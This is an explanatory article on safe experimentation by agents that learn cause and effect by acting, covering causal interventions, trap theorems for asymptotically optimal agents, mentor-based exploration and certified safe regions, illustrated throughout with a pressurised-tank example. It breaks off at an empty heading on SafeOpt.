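# Safe experimentation by agents that learn cause and effect by acting

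## Learning cause and effect by acting

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and chooses actions that change them, such as a robot or a program that tunes a phone network or runs a laboratory. Many agents start out without knowing what their actions do. They can find out by experiment, changing one thing and watching what else changes, and many questions about cause and effect can't be answered by watching alone. But an agent that experiments has to act before it knows the consequences, and some consequences are permanent. Safe experimentation is the study of how an agent can learn what causes what while keeping damage rare or small. It draws on causal inference, the study of how to work out causes from data, and on reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses trial and error to improve a numerical score.

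In one example, an agent controls an electric heater in a sealed tank. It sets the heater's power, h, in kilowatts (kW) and reads the pressure, P, in bar. The pressure is 1 bar with the heater off and rises by 0.5 bar per kilowatt, so P = 1 + 0.5h. The gauge adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, so about two-thirds of readings are within 0.2 bar of the true pressure. The tank bursts above 4 bar. The agent does not know that a vent sticks above 5 kW, adding another 2 bar.

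| Heater power | Pressure by the simple rule | True pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kW | 2.0 bar | 2.0 bar |
| 4 kW | 3.0 bar | 3.0 bar |
| 5 kW | 3.5 bar | 3.5 bar |
| 5.5 kW | 3.75 bar | 5.75 bar (bursts) |
| 6 kW | 4.0 bar | 6.0 bar (bursts) |

An agent that learned the simple rule perfectly from readings at 5 kW and below would put the limit at 6 kW. The real limit is 5 kW, and pressure readings below it show no sign of the vent.

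### Graphs, models and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The tank's graph has an arrow from heater to pressure. Anyone who knows about the vent would add arrows from heater to vent and from vent to pressure. A causal model is a causal graph plus a rule for how each variable responds to its causes, such as P = 1 + 0.5h. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses the standard formal version, the structural causal model. It has variables inside the model, background factors outside it, a function that computes each inside variable from its direct causes and its background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. An agent rarely has all of this. At best it has the graph, which shows each function's inputs but not the function itself.

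An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a chosen value x from outside. It replaces the function that normally determines X in the model with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged, which deletes the arrows into X in the graph. Observing that X equals x can therefore give a different probability for Y than setting X to x. Pr(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to equal x, while Pr(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone made X equal x in every case.

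The gap between the two usually comes from a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a clinic where the confounder is age, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 with patients spread evenly along it. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 and over, and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if they are younger than 0.4. Treatment 1 is slightly worse and lowers that threshold to, say, 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of them are old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. Yet 40% of patients would recover if everyone got treatment 0, and only 30% if everyone got treatment 1. An agent that relied on the recorded recovery rates would pick the worse treatment, however many records it had.

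### Telling graphs apart

Observation alone may not be enough to identify the causal graph, even when there are no hidden confounders. Suppose three variables X, Y and Z all move together, but X and Z are unrelated among cases that share the same value of Y. Three graphs would produce this pattern: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z, and X ← Y → Z. More observational data cannot distinguish them, but intervening on Y can. If the agent sets Y to different values, only Z responds under the first graph, only X under the second, and both under the third.

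Observation alone can identify some graphs. In X → Y ← Z, X and Z are unrelated overall and become related only among cases that share a value of Y, and no other three-variable graph produces that pattern. *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) sorts the 25 possible loop-free graphs on three variables into 11 classes whose members look alike to an observer. The largest class holds the six graphs in which every pair of variables has a direct link. For these graphs, observation shows that the links exist but not the direction of any of them.

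An experiment can also hide a causal link. When the agent sets X, it cuts any influence Y had on X. If Y doesn't respond, the agent knows that X does not cause Y, but it needs a second experiment, on Y, to find out whether Y causes X. Eberhardt and colleagues proved that for N variables, with N greater than 2, N − 1 experiments are enough to find the whole causal graph when each one randomizes a single variable, that is, sets it to values picked by chance.

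An agent can work out the causal structure by randomizing all but one of the variables, one at a time. Each experiment shows which of the other variables are directly linked, because cutting the arrows into one variable leaves the links among the rest intact. It also shows the direction of every link to the randomized variable, since the neighbours that respond are its effects and the rest are its causes. The agent doesn't need to randomize the last variable, because randomizing its neighbours gives the direction of its links. In the worst case, the agent needs one fewer experiment than there are variables, even if it chooses each experiment based on earlier results.

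This takes far fewer experiments than the textbook method of varying one thing while holding everything else constant. For ten genes, each with three levels of activity, the textbook method could take 295,245 experiments instead of nine. Randomizing several variables at once reduces the number further. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2012), by the same three authors, showed that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are then enough, or four for ten variables after rounding down.

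Both results rest on strong assumptions: there are no hidden confounders or feedback loops, no two causal paths cancel exactly, the data are perfect, and the agent can set any variable. With hidden confounders, the number of experiments needed is generally larger than N − 1, and Eberhardt and colleagues gave no bound for that case. The assumption that the agent can set any variable matters most for safety, because in the worst case the agent must disturb all but one of the variables, whatever they control. The bound also doesn't account for how expensive or damaging each experiment is.

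*DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025) describes an agent that first watches a simulated system at rest, then sets each variable in turn to a fixed value, tests which other variables shifted, and finally removes links that turn out to be indirect. In simulated linear systems with noise, it recovered graphs better than methods that only observe, except when it had very few steps to work with. The fixed value is twice the largest average seen in any variable while watching, which is high enough to make the effects stand out. Such a high setting does no harm in a simulation, but the same rule would burst the tank. If the heater has averaged 3 kW and the pressure 2.5 bar, the larger number is 3, so the agent would set the heater to 6 kW.

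### Fixing a variable and shifting it

An agent can learn from a variable without taking it over completely. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish structural (hard) interventions, which fix a variable, from parametric (soft) interventions, which only shift it. In their example, if an experimenter assigned people incomes at random, income would no longer depend on education or family background. It would still depend on both if the experimenter instead added $10,000 a year to what people already earn. On the tank, do(h = 3) overrides whoever normally runs the heater, while adding 0.3 kW to the operator's own setting preserves the operator's judgement. That may be very useful if the operator knows about the vent.

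However, shifting leaves confounding in place. Whatever drove the operator's choices still drives them, and if it also affects the pressure, the raw association between heater and pressure mixes its influence with the heater's. The agent therefore has to apply the shift at random and compare cases with and without it. When the agent intervenes on one variable at a time, both kinds of intervention need N − 1 experiments for N variables. Eberhardt and Scheines showed that with interventions on several variables at once, shifting needs only one experiment, because it cuts no arrows and so leaves every causal link detectable. That experiment needs more data, since the statistical tests have to take more variables into account together.

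The theory assumes that the agent has an action that directly changes exactly one variable. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, pointed out that real agents seldom do. A robot can move its arm, but it has no motor command for "set the switch to on", so it has to learn which movements do that. Lansdell tested this in a small simulated room with three buttons, one of which opened a door. The agent first watched for 20 steps while an object bounced around and sometimes hit the right button. It then had 10 steps to get out, too few to try every button. After about 200,000 practice trials, the agent learned to use what it had seen.

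### Three different tasks

"Learning cause and effect" covers several tasks, and it is easy to confuse results about one with results about another. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) separates three: finding the graph, measuring the size of effects when the graph is known, and finding a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. For the tank, these mean finding out whether the heater affects the pressure, how many bar each kilowatt adds, and what power to run at.

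The three questions need different experiments. Comparing 1 kW with 4 kW settles the first almost at once, because the pressures differ by 1.5 bar and the gauge error is only 0.2 bar. The second requires repeated readings at several powers. If the goal is to run the heater at the highest power the tank can withstand, the third depends on the power at which the pressure crosses 4 bar. The agent can answer the first two without going near that power. The N − 1 result applies only to the first question.

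An agent also does not always have to do the tasks in order. Ge and colleagues note that people often go straight from the graph to the policy. In the clinic, an agent could skip the graph as well. It could assign the two treatments by coin toss, count recoveries and choose treatment 0 without learning that age matters.

### How much causal knowledge an agent needs

The best argument so far for giving an agent a causal model, even if it can find a good action without one, is that it needs the model to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that must keep deciding well after someone intervenes on their environment by fixing variables, shifting them, or applying a random mixture of such changes. They measured performance by regret, the shortfall in expected score against the best possible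 policy. For almost all decision problems of the kind they studied, they proved that an agent with low regret under all these interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. The model is exact if regret is zero, and for small regret its errors grow in proportion to the regret. The proof presents the agent with a series of different mixtures of interventions and records where its preferred decision switches. Those points are enough to reconstruct the causal model's arrows and probabilities.

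The theorem has a gap just where safe experimentation begins. It covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast, and an agent that heats a tank plainly does affect it. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, did prove something similar for agents that act over many steps, though what such an agent must have learned is a predictive model, which need not settle every causal arrow. They showed how to recover, from the agent's choices alone, the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

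√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent.

For a flawless agent (δ = 0) with n = 51, the error in the estimated probability of a transition that happens half the time is at most 0.1. For a transition with probability 0.01, the error can be up to 0.02, so a model that gives it probability zero is still within the bound. Under the theorem, then, even a very capable agent may not know about rare accidents. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which is false when damage such as a burst tank cannot be undone.

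An agent can also gain some causal knowledge by watching others. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely by imitation on records of an expert. In each record, the expert faced a new causal graph of five variables, set each variable in turn to see its effects, and then chose the best intervention for raising a particular one. In the training graphs, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E, and the agent, now running its own experiments, found the link and earned close to the maximum reward. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent experimented only on those, even for combinations absent from its training. A language model trained only to predict text did something similar after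 seeing four worked examples, as long as the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

An agent can learn how to experiment without performing any experiments, provided the records it learns from contain someone else's interventions. The agent still had to intervene for itself when it met a new graph, because observation alone was not enough when Lampinen and colleagues tested it. They also expect agents with some active training to develop more robust strategies than agents that have only watched. Their graphs were small and free of loops. In the five-variable task, the agent copied the habit of setting every variable in turn, which was safe there because no setting could break anything.

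## Why an informative experiment can be dangerous

In most real systems, unlike the simulated graphs of Lampinen and colleagues, some settings do break things. An agent that sets every variable in turn will reach one of those settings sooner or later. There is an argument that this danger comes with learning by experiment itself, however carefully engineers build the agent. It has four premises:

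1. Observation leaves some causal questions open, so the agent has to intervene.
2. An intervention teaches the agent most where its model is least certain.
3. The agent has only that same uncertain model for judging which interventions do harm.
4. Some harm is permanent.

If all four are true, the agent can learn the most from the experiments whose safety it is least able to judge, and an agent that tries to learn everything will eventually do lasting damage.

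Suppose the agent in charge of the tank has taken dozens of readings between 1 and 5 kW. Another reading at 3 kW would add almost nothing, whereas one at 5.5 kW would extend its model to a power it has never tried. The simple rule puts 5.5 kW within the limit, but the agent has no data to rule out a higher pressure. That lack of data makes the experiment informative, but it also means the agent can't be sure the result will be safe.

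Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, calculated how quickly repeating an action becomes less informative in a simple case. An agent has two actions, each of which gives a reward with a fixed probability, and it starts by treating every possible probability as equally likely. The information it expects from trying an action again falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of earlier tries. It expects about 0.28 bits from the first try. If half the earlier tries gave a reward, it expects 0.06 bits from the eleventh and 0.007 from the hundred-and-first. An agent that picks experiments for their information therefore moves away from what it has already tried.

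The agent also can't ensure its safety by planning with an average of the possible models. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a plan can be safe in the average model and unsafe in reality. In an example similar to theirs, a robot is about to enter a room whose door either always opens from the inside or never does, with even odds. In the average of the two models, each push has a 50% chance of opening the door, so a robot that keeps pushing is sure to get out. In reality, there is a 50% chance that the robot will be trapped however many times it pushes.

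### How well the premises hold up

Observation alone can identify some causal graphs, and with the right graph an agent can compute some effects without intervening. The argument still holds if observation leaves open even one question that is dangerous to test, such as how the tank behaves above 5 kW when nobody has run it at that power.

A better objection is that safe actions can inform the agent about unsafe ones. Moldovan and Abbeel regarded this as essential because an agent has to learn about actions before trying them. It can do this if the unknowns are related, so that a result in one place changes its estimate for another. The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from points that the designers know to be safe and works cautiously outward. This helps a great deal when danger builds up gradually, but not when it starts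 abruptly, as in the tank, where going from 5 to 5.5 kW should add 0.25 bar but actually adds 2.25.

The strongest objection to the argument is that the agent could also get its safety knowledge from outside its own model. An engineer can write down the limit, or a person can supervise. Most proposed safeguards build on this idea. Cohen and colleagues compare it with childhood, in which parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly free of permanent harm, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. But the engineer or supervisor can only help if someone has already found out about the vent, perhaps by bursting a tank.

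The last objection is that many systems are easy to reset. A programmer can restore a deleted file from a backup and restart a crashed program. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 998,481 actions that agents running on the company's models took through outside tools, about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough, and the company's own model, Claude, classified the actions. Irreversible actions are also not necessarily harmful, since most emails do no damage. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to undo, so an agent that runs physical equipment could well have a higher share. The objection is right about most single actions, but an agent takes so many that some may still be irreversible.

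### The arithmetic of traps

A trap is a state from which the agent can never get back to where it could otherwise have been. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent has two actions, a and b. As long as it takes a, it earns a reward of 1 each round. If it ever takes b, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In another environment, a and b swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no basis for choosing its first action, so no algorithm can do well in both. Later authors call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

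The more untried actions an agent takes, the more likely it is that at least one is irreversible. If each has an independent 1% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one trap among 100 actions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives this chance for other values.

| Untried actions | 1% risk each | 0.1% risk each | 0.01% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
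| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Making each action ten times safer does not reduce the total risk if the agent then takes ten times as many actions. To keep the total risk over 100 actions below 5%, each action's risk has to be below about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Confirming such a low rate by trial alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 5,800 trials without an accident.

The calculation depends heavily on the risks being independent. If all 100 actions would be dangerous for the same reason, such as a single faulty vent, either all of them are traps or none is, and the chance of hitting one is back to 1%. Real cases are presumably somewhere in between. The more the actions have in common, the more the agent can learn about one from another.

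### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

The table assumes that the agent tries every action, but a sensible agent might stop early. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent can't stop if it must eventually perform as well as possible in every environment it might be in.

In their setting, an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It may have hidden parts, change over time and contain traps, and it never restarts. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h of past actions and results, is the reward the agent can expect from then on. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V(π, ν, h) for this value and V*(ν, h) for the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point.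 The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

V*(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h) → 0 as the history grows, with probability 1.

This requirement is modest in one respect, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, not from where it started. An agent in a trap where every action earns nothing therefore counts as optimal.

The theorem also assumes that the value in the true environment never gets arbitrarily close to 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it never reaches a point where it can expect only near-maximal rewards. Without this assumption, an agent might find a perfect situation and have no reason to explore further.

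The core of the proof is a lemma that such an agent must try everything. From any recognizable situation that keeps coming up, the agent will follow any course of action that a program could carry out, for any number of steps, infinitely often. If it gave up after a certain number of tries, there would be another possible environment that is identical to the real one until the next try, after which every reward is maximal forever. Since the agent never makes that try, it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment it is always one try away from a value of 1, yet by No Heaven its own value stays below that. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't optimal in every environment after all. For example, if the tank's agent never runs the heater at 6 kW, it is ignoring a possible world in which doing so earns the maximum reward forever, which is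 absurd but not contradicted by anything the agent has observed.

Lasting harm then follows from the same arithmetic as before. Cohen and colleagues call an event "accessible infinitely often" if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with probability at least ε. By the lemma, the agent follows that course of action again and again, without limit. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that no recognizable opportunity to cause it keeps coming up.

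If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in the words of Cohen and colleagues, incapacitated. They chose "incapacitated" because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom of action before it could no longer destroy itself. It can be good for a narrower event to become inaccessible. The tank's agent might burst the tank, but an engineer might also replace the vent or limit the heater to 5 kW, and then no experiment could burst it.

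They proved a slightly weaker version for agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average. For these agents, either the event happens or it stops being accessible with any regular frequency. Together, the two results cover the main agents that researchers had shown to be asymptotically optimal in general environments, including one that repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its beliefs and acts as if it were true.

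### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem puts no limit on how long an agent might run before the fatal experiment. It might run for a thousand years, so the theorem matters little for a machine that will work for ten. The designer of such a machine needs to know the probability that it will hit a trap within those ten years, which depends on how often the agent explores and how common traps are.

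The result also doesn't apply to agents with good prior knowledge. The proof relies on the agent taking seriously every environment a computer could simulate, including ones where an action that once led to disaster leads to paradise by the hundredth attempt. An agent whose designers have ruled out such environments has no reason to keep checking for them. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, which meant giving up asymptotic optimality.

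An agent that simply maximizes expected reward under its beliefs can make the same choice. Cohen and colleagues describe a case where action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 gives nothing until some unknown time and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to action 1 never giving a reward and one quarter to its giving one from the start. Trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, against 0.50 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 will ever give a reward drops below 1%. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent should stop exploring. It may therefore miss out on a better action forever, which asymptotic optimality rules out.

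An agent that stops experimenting can still be unsafe, because it avoids traps only if its prior beliefs happen to make them look bad. The theorem is best read as a reason to stop requiring that an agent eventually act perfectly in every possible environment.

### Assuming that every mistake can be forgiven

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other if it acts suitably. Moldovan and Abbeel put this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complained that authors present the assumption as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in practice. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't get back into the air.

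The assumption works because it limits the loss from any single mistake. If a burst tank repaired itself within a day, the agent would lose one day's output, which is 0.1% of a run of 1,000 days and a smaller share of a longer run. If the tank stays burst and the accident happens on day 10, the agent loses 99% of the run. The agent can therefore try everything and still average close to the best possible performance if the tank repairs itself, but its average never recovers if the tank stays burst.

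Even research on cautious exploration can assume that no mistake is permanent. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explicitly assumes that the environment is ergodic, which means the agent can always get back to any state it has left. Other work resets the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, so it can recover from any mistake. A less obvious way to avoid the problem of permanent mistakes is to judge the agent only against what was still possible after its earlier errors. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well by that standard in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

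Moldovan and Abbeel proposed restricting the agent's behaviour so that the assumption stays true with a chosen probability. Someone may recall the agent at any moment, and it must then be able to get home with a probability of at least δ, given what it doesn't know about its environment. Because the agent may not know which of the possible environments it is in, it needs a single return plan that works across them, rather than a separate plan for each. Checking whether any behaviour meets this condition is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but which rules out some safe exploration. In simulations that included Martian terrain, their agent explored better than standard methods, which tend to get stuck when traps exist.

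### Letting someone else explore

If exploring is dangerous, an agent can leave it to someone who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that does this. Most of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its beliefs. At other times, it hands control to a mentor, which may be a person or another program, and observes what happens.

The difficulty is deciding when to hand control to the mentor. Mentee keeps probabilities for how its environment works and how the mentor behaves. It calculates how much those probabilities would change, on average, if the mentor took over for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that Mentee's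 performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee can also outperform the mentor by combining what the mentor has shown it into something better.

Mentee was tested on a simulated grid of 10 by 10 squares. Some squares held dispensers that paid a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and others held traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Because the mentor was never wrong about traps, the experiment can't show what happens when a mentor makes mistakes.

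Mentee's designers acknowledge that only its exploration is safe. When it acts on its own, it may generalize badly from its observations and enter a trap that it predicts will yield a reward.

Kosoy's agent checks its own actions as well. In each round it can act directly or delegate to an advisor. Kosoy requires the advisor to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with a probability above some minimum ε. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Before each move, it checks whether the advisor might take the action it plans to take under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe,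 because a sane advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates.

A mediocre advisor can therefore be enough. On the tank, an operator who picks settings at random from 0 to 5 kW would be enough, as long as the operator sometimes picks the best one. Kosoy proved that the agent's average shortfall goes to zero as it plans further ahead, and that the number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the planning horizon. A horizon 10,000 times longer therefore leads to about ten times as many delegations. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the guarantee gets weaker as the number of hypotheses grows. The true environment also has to be among the hypotheses. If every hypothesis omits the vent, the agent may judge 5.5 kW safe without asking.

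### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A real agent rarely meets the same situation twice, so it can't rely on asking about each one once. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied agents that face a stream of new situations. In each round, the agent either chooses an action or asks a mentor, and every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances across all rounds, so a low average risk is not enough. The agent never finds out how risky an action was and learns only from the mentor.

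The first result is that an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the range of situations into many sections, each with one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one. Knowing which is which in one section gives no clue about the others. With a million rounds and 10,000 sections, a wrong action might carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexamined and has to guess there, so its chance of surviving the whole run is about 1 in 77,000.

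The agent does much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by ordinary means. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that in this case, both the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help go to zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent takes the action it thinks the mentor would choose if it has seen the mentor choose that action in a nearby situation, and otherwise it asks. The result relies on what they call local generalization, which means that using in situation x the action the mentor would choose in situation x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

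In the tank example, if distance means the difference in kilowatts, a small step past 5 kW completely changes the outcome, and the condition holds only with an L so large that the guarantee becomes useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. It answers that a good description of the situation would treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as far apart. This is true, but writing such a description requires already knowing where the danger begins.

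The 2025 work extended the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps and infinitely many states. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and acts independently, so an agent that falls into a trap can't count as optimal. However, the agent may have to ask the mentor many questions. Ignoring constants, the proven limit on questions over T rounds is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten. The agent must also measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to do.

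Mentee's own actions could still be fatal. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this problem with an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a reward of −L as possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the value the agent expects falls to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent keeps learning, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

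The agent's performance provably catches up with that of its best mentor. If a short program can recognize an event and L is large enough, the agent will also provably never be the first to cause that event. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L required. No computer can run this agent exactly, because it considers every computable environment. The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it may not achieve a valuable new result that no mentor could achieve.

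Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that has nobody to ask but can choose to do nothing. Doing nothing always earns zero, while acting can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. They proved that an agent that acts in the first round whatever the situation can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. But caution can't help if every situation is far from anything familiar, because then the agent has nowhere safe to start learning. Between these extremes, an agent that experiments only in situations close to familiar ones can learn when to act. This requires doing nothing to be safe, as it is for the tank, where the agent can switch the heater off, but not for a helicopter in mid-air.

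### What the helper must be able to do

All the guarantees that involve a helper depend on the helper not making the fatal mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove only that the agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor, and they suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. An operator who believes the simple rule for the tank would try 5.5 kW, and an agent that learned from this operator would do the same.

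The helper only has to act safely when in control, which is easier than spotting what is wrong with an agent's plan. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person might never carry out some complicated and disastrous series of actions, simply because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger if an agent proposed it. A helper who only approves or blocks actions therefore needs to know more than one who demonstrates them.

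A helper must also cope with situations the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the consequences of what others did. For example, a pilot who never crashes from a normal approach may still be unable to save an aircraft already in a spin. A helper who is too timid also teaches the agent little. Kosoy's advisor must sometimes take the best action, and an operator who never goes above 2 kW gives the agent no evidence that 5 kW is safe.

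In practice, people who supervise AI agents mostly approve actions or interrupt them, and they approve less often as they gain experience. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool actions in its sample appeared to have a human involved in some way. New users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying attention. Interrupting works well for mistakes that someone can reverse. For a trap, the helper has to step in before the action, and the agent has to recognize that it should ask. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be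 stopping at the right moments.

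## Safe regions and how an agent enlarges them

An agent with nobody to ask can still keep to actions it has good reason to believe are safe. A safe region is the set of actions that keep the system within its limits with at least a stated probability. For the tank, with its limit of 4 bar, that is every power from 0 to 5 kW. The agent doesn't know this range, so it works within a smaller region that it has certified, meaning that its data and assumptions together imply that the actions in it are safe. By testing actions inside this region, it learns about actions just outside and can add some of them.

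The stated probability can apply to each action or to the whole run. The difference is large because small risks add up over many actions, as they do with traps. The main methods therefore aim for the stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes an unsafe action during the whole run. With δ = 0.01, at least 99 runs in 100 should have no unsafe actions.

### Other meanings of "safe"

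Much work on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker standard, the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes its reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. In the version that Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) describe in *Do No Harm*, the cost is negative whenever the system is within its limits, so safe moments can offset unsafe ones. If the cost is the pressure minus 4 bar, nine rounds at 2 kW cost −2 each and one round at 5.5 kW costs 1.75, for a total of −16.25. The agent stays within its cost limit even though the 5.5 kW round bursts the tank. Vaskov and colleagues use the worst moment of each run instead of the sum, but they still average over runs, so many good runs can offset a few bad ones.

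Safety and low regret don't guarantee each other. An agent that always ran the heater at 1 kW would be safe but would fall further behind the best policy every day. An agent that burst one tank on its way to 5 kW, and got a new one the next morning, could have very low average regret. In *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) handled the two requirements separately, first modifying an existing algorithm to respect safety limits in every round, then proving that its total regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

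Vaskov and colleagues propose another standard, counterfactual harm, which compares what the agent caused with what would have happened under a default safe policy, such as braking or switching the heater off. Write v(agent) for the largest amount by which the system exceeds its limit under the agent, and v(default) for the same amount under the default policy. Leaving out the discount on later violations, the harm is the expected value of

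max(0, v(agent) − max(0, v(default))).

Suppose a tank with a 4.0 bar limit is already overheating and would peak at 4.3 bar even if the agent switched the heater off. If the agent leaves the heater on and the pressure peaks at 4.8 bar, the violation is 0.8 bar, but the harm is only the 0.5 bar that the agent could have prevented. An agent that is penalized during training for violations it could not have prevented may face ever-growing penalties and fail to learn.

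The comparison has to use the same random events for both policies, for example the same patch of ice. Suppose the agent's choice prevents a violation of 1 bar in half of all cases and causes one in the other half. The choice does harm in half the cases, even though the average violation is unchanged.

Vaskov and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated rover with uncertain grip and a simulated truck parking its trailer, with 20,000 random starts each. The rover did harm in 2% of trials when its training limited the probability of harm, compared with 3% to 10% under eight methods that did not measure harm this way. Limiting the amount of harm worked best for the truck, which did harm in 11% of trials, compared with 14% to 23%.

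These figures describe finished policies. The agents learned in simulation, where thousands of copies ran at once and crashes did no damage. A policy can be very safe once learned, even if the agent crashed many times while learning it. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues draw this distinction in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) for Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that use a probabilistic model to decide which settings to test next. Constrained Bayesian optimization requires only the final settings to be acceptable, while safe Bayesian optimization requires this of every setting tested. An intermediate kind allows a fixed number of failures. The tank's agent is allowed no failures, so it needs the safe kind.

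### How SafeOpt works

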